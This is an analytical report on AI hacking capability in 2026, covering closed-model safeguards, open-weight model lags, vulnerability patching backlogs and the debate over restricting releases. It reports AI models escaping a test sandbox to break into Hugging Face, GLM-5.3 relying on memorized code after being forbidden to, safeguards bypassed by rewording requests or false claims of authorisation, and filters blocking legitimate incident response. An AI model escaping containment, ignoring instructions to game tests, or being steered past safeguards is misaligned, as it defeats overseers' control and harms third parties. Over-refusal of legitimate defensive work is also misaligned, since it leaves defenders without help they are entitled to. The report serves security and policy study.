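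PyTorchKR's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, explains that the rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Safeguards during development address a risk that customer vetting can't, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. ITmedia NEWS (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that OpenAI limited the released version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

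In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help keep an honest tester's agent off other people's servers. It does less to stop a user who lies about the scope, so OpenAI still offers the model through Daybreak.

### The pause on new releases

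Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first major stage of building it, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's parameters and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, but they seem to belong to this separate decision, since the release pause depends on the filters.

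A more capable model makes each missed malicious request more harmful. In the earlier example, that would justify a stricter filter even if it blocked hundreds of honest requests for each additional malicious request it caught. Delaying the model's release until a filter makes fewer errors of both kinds would avoid blocking some of those honest requests, but it would also delay access for people whose work has nothing to do with security.

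### Blocked defensive work

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people writing essays and spreadsheets, so it is a poor measure of how often security professionals trigger the safeguards. Mishcon de Reya tested the model and found that legitimate professionals triggered them during routine work that wouldn't be useful to an attacker.

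Independent testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the transfer rate was 100%. The 30-day retention rule, meant to catch attackers, also led some testers to withhold their private prompts, which limited outside scrutiny of the model.

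In September, Anthropic's cybersecurity filters still raised more false alarms than its best filters. Anthropic said false alarms were rarest in the filters for biology, attempts to copy its models and the development of advanced language models.

The best-known case of blocked defensive work followed the July 2026 break-in, when Hugging Face staff submitted large numbers of the intruder's commands and exploits to closed models to analyse records of the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", in a statement quoted by Willison.

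The company didn't say which closed models it had tried, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 was one of them. But Anthropic classifies log analysis and incident response as benign, so by its standard the blocks were errors. The errors are understandable, because a record of an attack contains much of the same text as an attack in progress.

Willison, a software developer, argues that safeguards like these may make people less safe, since they obstruct defenders while some attackers use models without them. The Hugging Face case supports the claim that safeguards obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how many attacks the same safeguards prevented. The staff also found another way to complete the analysis, so the case doesn't show that the blocks did lasting damage.

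Vetted access might have avoided the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. An organisation responding to a break-in can't easily wait for a provider to review its application. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

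## How hacking capability spreads beyond the closed models

Hugging Face could fall back on GLM-5.2 because the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published its parameters. Anyone else could download them too, including future intruders. AI hacking capability has spread quickly from the few who first had it to wider groups of actors, a process called diffusion. By December 2026, an open-weight model performed about as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 in some of AISI's simulated networks.

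### What spreads, and by which routes

An operator needs a capable model, an agent framework and the skill to use both, and these spread at different speeds. A framework is ordinary software, so people can copy it within minutes and keep sharing it after the original disappears. Most of the exposed ARTEX control panels first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the software. A model's ability is much harder to copy unless the developer publishes the parameters, because training costs so much. Skill used to spread the slowest because people had to learn it by practice, but a good model can now supply some of it.

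A model's ability spreads most directly when its parameters are published. It can also spread from closed models, for example when criminals resell stolen or fraudulent accounts. The NCSC has seen attackers use both these accounts and cheap open models. The buyer of an account usually gets the model with its safeguards, and loses access when the developer closes the account.

Axios reports that underground marketplaces also sell closed models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, models that criminals built, and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. Buyers are partly paying for skill, because the seller has already done the difficult setup.

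A rival developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The developer needs access to the answers but not to the stronger model's parameters. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made this way without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. It's hard to tell, though, how much of such a model's ability came from copied answers and how much from the developer's own training.

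Someone who stole a closed model's parameters would get all of its capabilities at once and could run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic gave the security of its parameters as a main reason for delaying its next model.

A competitor can also reach the same level through its own work. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says in its public description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the base model is the same as GLM-5.2's and that all the gains came from post-training, the stage after the initial training on huge amounts of text. Z.ai also says GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar increase, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*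 (2026).

Only two months separated the two models. Because GLM-5.2's parameters were already public, other groups with enough computing power and expertise could have tried the same kind of training.

### Why safeguards on an open-weight model don't bind its user

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model sends the developer nothing, so the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but the user can change the parameters that hold that training. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

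Even unmodified open models often help with hacking. The *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

Anthropic's researchers judged GLM-5.3's safeguards to be weaker still. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai. However, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it.

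Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks for more safety testing and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This was a short version of the vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, and it no longer restricted who could use the model once the parameters were public.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. It gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare before anyone can use a similar ability without safeguards. But the length of the lag depends on what counts as a match.

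The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its lag behind the closed models depends on the measure. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April, which puts K3 less than four months behind. On average, however, K3 only reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That suggests a lag of about five months.

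The two institutes also had K3 write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models got as far as running code of their choice for about 20 of them on average, but K3 never did.

Developers can also make their models look closer to the frontier by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier in April 2026, while CAISI (2026) estimated eight months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it had chosen its tests in advance and some of them weren't public. However, cybersecurity was only one of the five subjects it covered.

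CAISI combined the results with a method that researchers developed for scoring exams. It estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using the formula

chance of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI measures the lag by finding when the best American models were at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level.

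In July, AISI published its first analysis of the lag in hacking alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them. A model may also get stuck in a network because it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

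Estimates for GLM-5.3 vary even more. Z.ai reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, combined scores from several cybersecurity tests and found a longer lag.

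| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's selection, all subjects | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's result on CyberGym | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
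| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking | Leading US models | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined hacking score | Best closed models | 6–7 months |

The newest estimate of the lag is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of about four months, or five if measured to November, when Kimi's parameters became available to download. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

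*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, since a model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The two Astra models had taken over Zero Energy, but neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could.

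If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. That fits the NCSC's forecast that the best abilities of today's closed models will probably reach open models during 2027. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its data whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has since matched a successor to Mythos Preview, which makes the forecast more credible, but open models could still take longer to match the next jump.

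All of these lags may overstate the advantage closed models give a criminal. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters in its own tests and the joint one to measure their full ability. Most users can't do that, so a model that is months behind in a test may already be better for writing an exploit.

### Known flaws and new ones

Open models have caught up faster on structured tasks, where the tester supplies a defined problem, than on finding new flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. The model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in the previous two months or so, on structured security tasks, but it was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

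Z.ai has since reported much stronger results for finding vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, including 1,097 rated medium severity or higher and some about 40 years old. These are the developer's own figures, and the curl maintainers' experience with Anthropic's scanner is a reason to treat them with caution.

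Tests of how well models find flaws can also mislead. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with a memorized original, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. When Irregular forbade the use of remembered code in other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used it anyway. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so the problem doesn't necessarily make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

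GLM-5.3 did worse when Irregular tested whole attacks. It completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

An experiment with the Firefox browser gives better evidence about real software. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, written for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to do this for each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It succeeded with all six, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The result was a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

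A published fix reveals a lot about the flaw it repairs, so much of this work was structured. But the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. GLM-5.3 therefore seems able to find at least some zero-days in a heavily tested program. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

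The $1,000 also leaves out most of the cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or at least $16,700 per version, including the experiments needed to build a realistic test environment. A criminal might spend less, or could spread the cost over more versions, but Firefox now updates every week, so each exploit would not work for long. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker would also have to get Firefox users to visit the page.

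### A hundred agents against one person

*I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) describes a less controlled test of what open models can do with little help from their user. In September 2026, Shrivu Shankar, who had built many small software projects, instructed about 100 agents to break into any of Shankar's own online accounts. The agents ran for five hours on rented hardware. They used versions that other people had altered to not refuse requests, based on GLM-5.3, a smaller GLM-5.3 model and a small DeepSeek model. The ordinary version of GLM-5.3 had refused the job.

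Shankar gave the agents a name and a short instruction, to imitate an unsophisticated attacker who knows little about the target. The agents had to work out which accounts and websites belonged to Shankar.

The agents got into three accounts through software flaws, all in old side projects and demonstrations that Shankar had written. They claimed to have found three other flaws, but these had no real effect or weren't convincing. They got into two more accounts by guessing passwords, at least one of which was a simple variation on a leaked password. They also tried 16 times to deceive people and found some sensitive personal information.

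In roughly 500 hours of agent time, the agents got into five accounts, none of them among the most important. They didn't get into Shankar's email, password manager or bank accounts, and they found no zero-day in anyone else's software.

Most people would be harder to attack through software flaws because they have never put their own programs online. The password results probably apply more widely. A determined attacker, though, would have written better instructions, coordinated the agents and continued for longer than an afternoon. Shankar also monitored the agents as they ran, using GLM-5.3 to flag any that were stuck or doing something risky. The experiment is some evidence that open models can search for a person's neglected accounts with little guidance, but it had only one target, so it can't show how often this would work on other people.

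Shankar could consent to attacks on the accounts, but not on behalf of the companies that ran some of the websites. The agents were told there were no restrictions "even if illegal", and they tried passwords on any site that allowed it.

### Computing and skill as barriers

The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary laptop. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and Shankar rented similar hardware. Aaron Walton of Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models need considerable expertise and computing power.

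Money is a weaker barrier than hardware, because many companies will run an open model for a fee. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These companies could monitor how customers use the models, but Ament and colleagues say that no provider, including Z.ai, blocked their work on browser exploits, which they had described as a security exercise.

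Open models aren't always cheaper than closed models of the same ability. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model at a similar level, DeepSeek cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test.

A low price can make up for a low success rate. By the break-even formula, a $1.19 attempt can succeed 1/71 as often as an $85 attempt and still need the same payout. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's networks cost about $42 each to run. If failed attempts cost the same, three successes in ten put the break-even value at $140, which few criminals would struggle to pay. But a low price doesn't help with a job the model can't do no matter how many times someone tries, such as getting through a network like Zero Energy.

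Skill may be the more important barrier, but that barrier is also getting lower. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that computers let people do things they don't know how to do themselves. In the 1990s, breaking into systems took expertise. Later, people with little understanding could run attack tools that experts had written, and AI now lets them attempt much more. The essay adds that doctors and engineers also learn professional norms during their long training, which people who get the same abilities from a machine may never learn.

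Schneier also says that smaller open models, especially in groups, are "just as good" as the leading closed ones, but the measured lags contradict that for the hardest work. His argument requires only that open models be good enough to attack the neglected systems that most criminals target. Sanabria noted in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that years-old flaws still work well for opportunistic attackers.

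People also need time to put a new model to use. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks, Lambert still broadly held that view but was nervous about it. The gap between the release and the wave is consistent with attackers needing a few weeks to connect a new model to their frameworks and learn what it does well, but the timing alone can't show that GLM-5.3 caused the wave.

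The clearest case of AI replacing skill involved closed models. In June 2026 the research group OALABS described a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions. The models found the exposed services, wrote the exploits and collected the data. Their safeguards flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the hacker could have done the same by June with an open model running on his own machine, though nobody has tested this.

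Uren also thought in June that experts gained the most from open models, and that attackers couldn't yet just ask one to run a whole campaign. The hacker's mistakes suggest that some skill still matters. He had edited his CV on the compromised server he was using for attacks, so OALABS could read his full name, where he lived and where he had studied.

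## Which actors gain and lose from the restrictions

How much a group loses from the restrictions on closed models depends mainly on what else it can use. The table lists the agents each group can run now and what would change if developers removed their safeguards and sold their strongest models to anyone.

| Actor | With the safeguards | Without them | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
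| States | Their own models, open-weight models and, for some allies, vetted access | The best closed models too | Little for states with their own models, more for those that depend on foreign ones |
| Organised criminal groups | Open-weight models and resold accounts | The best closed models, bought directly | Set-up work, lost accounts and some months' delay on difficult targets |
| Lone offenders | Closed models they mislead, or rented open-weight models | The best closed models, which would supply most of the skill | Potentially a lot, because they have little skill of their own |
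| Independent bounty hunters | Filtered public models, open-weight models and, if approved, vetted access | The same models as large firms | Blocked work and lost races for bounties |
| Large vetted firms | Restricted models such as Mythos 5 | The same models, but attackers would have them too | Security checks and monitoring, in return for a head start |
| Small organisations | Filtered public models and scanning products | Cheap, thorough tests of their own systems | The tests they can't run |
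| Volunteer maintainers | Filtered public models and, for some projects, free scans | Their own searches with the best models, if they can pay | Dependence on other people's searches |

### Attackers

States with strong hacking forces lose the least. In November 2026, the NCSC said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models. RUSI notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has also reported significant progress on its own system for finding vulnerabilities.

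The restrictions may harm a friendly country more than a hostile one. RUSI warns that Britain relies on a few foreign suppliers, whose prices, safety rules or export controls could leave its defenders without tools. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 is an example of that risk.

Organised criminal groups can do without closed models more easily than lone offenders, because they spread the cost of setting up an open-weight model over many attacks. If the set-up takes 100 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $5,000, which is $5 per attack for a group that makes 1,000 attacks and $250 per attack for an offender who makes 20.

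Restrictions should hurt lone offenders most, since they rely on the model for skill. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with closed models is a counterexample. Uren reports that the hacker told the models he was doing an authorised test, and reworded his requests less aggressively when they flagged one. This worked every time. But he used older models, and Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing even when the user claims to have permission.

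### Defenders

Those filters also block bounty work. In the earlier bounty example, each candidate bug cost $75 in computing and checking and made an average profit of $78. If filters stop the agent on one candidate in five, after the hunter has paid for the computing but before anyone checks the result, the profit falls to about $52. Hunters who get vetted access can avoid this loss. OpenAI has described expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a May 2026 paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws.

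Large vetted firms gain the most because they can search their own products for bugs before attackers have comparable models. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Small organisations mostly use software that other people write, so they benefit when vetted firms fix it. But they lose the chance to have an agent test their own networks cheaply for forgotten passwords and unpatched machines. Scanning products offer part of the benefit without giving customers the model. TNW (2026) reports that a product Anthropic announced in August scans with Mythos but doesn't let customers use the model for anything else.

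Volunteer maintainers get free help, but they get much of the resulting work too. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanning service that sent curl its 45 reports. The service accepts established projects that matter to many users' security, and suits those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. Projects with the worst backlogs are therefore least able to use it. In August Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, including grants for patching.

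### The two arguments

Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing is that restriction buys time:

1. Vetted defenders get the strongest models first, and attackers can't match them until an open-weight model catches up.
2. Defenders use that time to find the flaws that attackers would later find.
3. They fix the flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers catch up.
4. Restriction therefore prevents attacks that an immediate public release would have made possible.

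Critics such as Uren and Willison think the restrictions mainly handicap defenders:

1. Criminals can use open-weight models or resold accounts.
2. These are good enough for the attacks most criminals want to carry out.
3. Honest users follow the rules, so the safeguards block their work.
4. Restriction therefore hinders defence more than it hinders attack.

Both arguments can be right, but about different targets. The first depends on there being a lag, which has recently been about four to seven months for hacking ability, and on defenders using it well. The second depends on the lag making little difference to criminals.

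It's hard to test whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers would. In the smart contract search, models from two rival companies found what appear to be the same two flaws, which suggests that the overlap can be large. Anthropic's public ledger of findings may be further evidence, since it listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

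But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as findings that match another of Anthropic's own findings, so they don't show that anyone else found the flaws. Flaws that were already known are listed as "withdrawn", a category that has only 419 entries and also includes findings removed for other reasons.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Early fixes may have kept that number low, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The number is also close to normal, since attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 by the end of that year, which would be about four out of 442.

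### Whether repairs arrive in time

The third premise of the first argument has the most evidence against it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's figures for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
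| Findings fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of fixes by about 23. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later.

VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are findings the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every finding for which a patch appeared after the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though it may still be too low because some projects fix flaws without announcing them. Some of the reports were wrong. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the first 1,596 without human review, at maintainers' request.

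Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably covers only completed patches. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* explains why better models don't remove this limit. Its cost model, slightly simplified, is

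cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing the fix + maintainers' review) ÷ number of real flaws

Better models make it cheaper to search for vulnerabilities, but people still do much of the remaining work. In one campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If experts earned $100 to $250 an hour and spent half an hour to two hours on each report, checking them all would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The paper's rough guess for searching is $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. These figures are illustrative, not Mozilla's actual costs, but they suggest that checking would be expensive even if searching were free.

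Someone has to check AI findings, and it helps if the finder does. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Cornelißen, who runs a small service that checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That figure is self-reported and covers only 15 projects.

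Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can. Mozilla fixed, in a single version of Firefox, 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview. The public Glasswing figures leave out such repairs by partners, so they understate the programme's achievements. Companies using another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But that product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so its success also supports giving more defenders access to capable models.

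A published fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known, exploited flaws in equipment such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. For some flaws, even quick installation is too late, because attackers had used about 29% of the 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 on or before the day of publication. The first argument for restriction is that it helps find such flaws privately and early, so these cases support its aim, even though they also show how little time users have.

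### Whether weaker models hold attackers back

Attackers with weaker models do worse against difficult targets. The open-weight Kimi models failed on the Chrome exploits and on Zero Energy, where the best closed models succeeded at least some of the time. A criminal who needs to break into a network like Zero Energy has a good reason to want the restricted models.

Most criminals can choose easier targets. In the September 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites, each breach had to bring in about $50 to cover the cost of using the models. If a weaker model cost the same per attempt and succeeded half as often, the break-even value would rise to $100. That would halve the number of victims, but the crime would still be profitable if access sold for several hundred dollars. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient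 without fundamentally changing their goals, so most criminals will probably continue to choose neglected systems.

The evidence that criminals have moved to open-weight models is less clear, and Aaron Walton of Expel thought they still favoured closed ones. This may be because closed models work better, in which case restrictions would hurt criminals, or because the safeguards rarely hinder them.

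Defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face's staff did, though people who make the second argument tend to assume that only criminals can. Defenders who switch lose time and some ability, but they can still respond. The safeguards most hurt defenders who have no alternative ready when an attack begins.

### Lag and repair speed

A simple example shows when each argument holds. Suppose the strongest models can find 200 flaws that weaker models miss. Under restriction, vetted defenders have these flaws to themselves until an open-weight model catches up. If they fix the same proportion of the remaining flaws each month, then

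share fixed in time = 1 − 0.5^(lag ÷ time to fix half)

Suppose also that the safeguards stop honest testers from getting 40 easier flaws fixed, which attackers can already exploit. If all the flaws are equally harmful, restriction is worthwhile when defenders fix more than 40 of the 200 in time, counting a flaw as fixed only when users have installed the patch.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Fixed within a one-month lag | Fixed within a five-month lag |
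|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 194 |
| 8 months | 17 | 70 |
| 24 months | 6 | 27 |

With a five-month lag, restriction is worthwhile if defenders can fix half the flaws within about 15 months, but a one-month lag shortens that to about three months. If criminals can buy reliable, unfiltered use of the restricted models from a reseller, the lag is effectively zero and restriction fails no matter how fast defenders fix flaws.

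The open-source repairs under Project Glasswing fit the middle row at best. At a rate of 39% in just over five months, fixing half the flaws takes about seven and a half months, and users then still have to install the patches. With a five-month lag, restriction would be worthwhile at that speed, but not by a wide margin. If the safeguards left 80 easier flaws open instead of 40, restriction would do more harm than good.

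The example assumes that the restrictions make honest testers miss the same 40 flaws whatever the lag. If developers relaxed their safeguards as soon as an open-weight model caught up, honest testers would miss fewer flaws when the lag was shorter, and the result would depend mostly on repair speed. Either way, the first argument works best for companies that own their code and can update their customers quickly. The second is more convincing for old systems that nobody maintains, because a longer lag doesn't help if nobody repairs them.

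### Training agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should train offensive agents under strict control. They consider attacks by agents inevitable because safeguards don't bind users of open-weight models and attackers can make up for a lack of skill with many cheap attempts. A defender who only looks for individual flaws may also fail to predict how an attacker will combine them.

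First, they propose building tests that cover a whole attack, because existing tests miss important steps, such as combining several exploits. Second, they propose training agents through practice in simulated networks, instead of giving a general model a fixed plan written by experts. Such networks suit this kind of training because an exploit visibly succeeds or fails. Third, they propose keeping the trained agents in isolated, audited environments, recording everything the agents do, and using the results to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers would test each version and decide where it could run based on its ability.

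Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that training may be harder than in other fields, because good records of real attacks are scarce and attacks change. They accept that training is difficult. Criminals may also avoid agents because they're unreliable, but the researchers answer that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once they became cheap enough. Progress in AI may stall, which would make the investment less urgent, but they argue that planning for a stall would be risky.

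Events since February have supported those last two answers. Criminals were using agents widely by the autumn. The best CyberGym score in the paper was 28.9%, but by October Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that models were finding over 85% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. Z.ai has also shown that practice in controlled environments can greatly improve a model's hacking.

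But Z.ai then published the model, so this kind of training can help attackers as soon as a developer releases the result. Zhuo and colleagues call for strict network isolation and limited access to tools, but isolation looks less safe after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face.

Separating attack from defence may be harder than the paper suggests. An agent that explains exactly why a program is vulnerable and how to reproduce the problem gives an attacker much of what they need. Agents that only find more flaws would also add to the maintainers' backlog. The case for training agents is stronger if they also produce tested patches, or show which known flaws an attacker could combine so that maintainers can fix those first.

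### Limits on open release

The main reason to limit open-weight releases is that nobody can reverse them. A delay would also give defenders more time to fix flaws. In the middle row of the example, extending the lag from five months to eight would raise the number fixed in time from 70 to 100.

That works only if every developer with a comparable model takes part. If four of five developers hold back and the fifth publishes, the lag is as short as if all five had published. An American or British law wouldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer.

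Limits on open models would also hurt some defenders, such as governments that need to examine secret code and companies whose requests closed models refuse. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* adds that when only a small group can use a model, outsiders can't check how many of its findings are false or how much work it creates for maintainers. But running an open model takes computing power and expertise, so publishing one doesn't by itself enable volunteers to protect their projects.

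Uren's objection is convincing against a permanent ban, but less so against a short delay. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which was the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so security partners with early access could have made good use of the delay if they fixed their own code quickly. Two weeks was much too short for the volunteer projects that still hadn't fixed most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them after five months.
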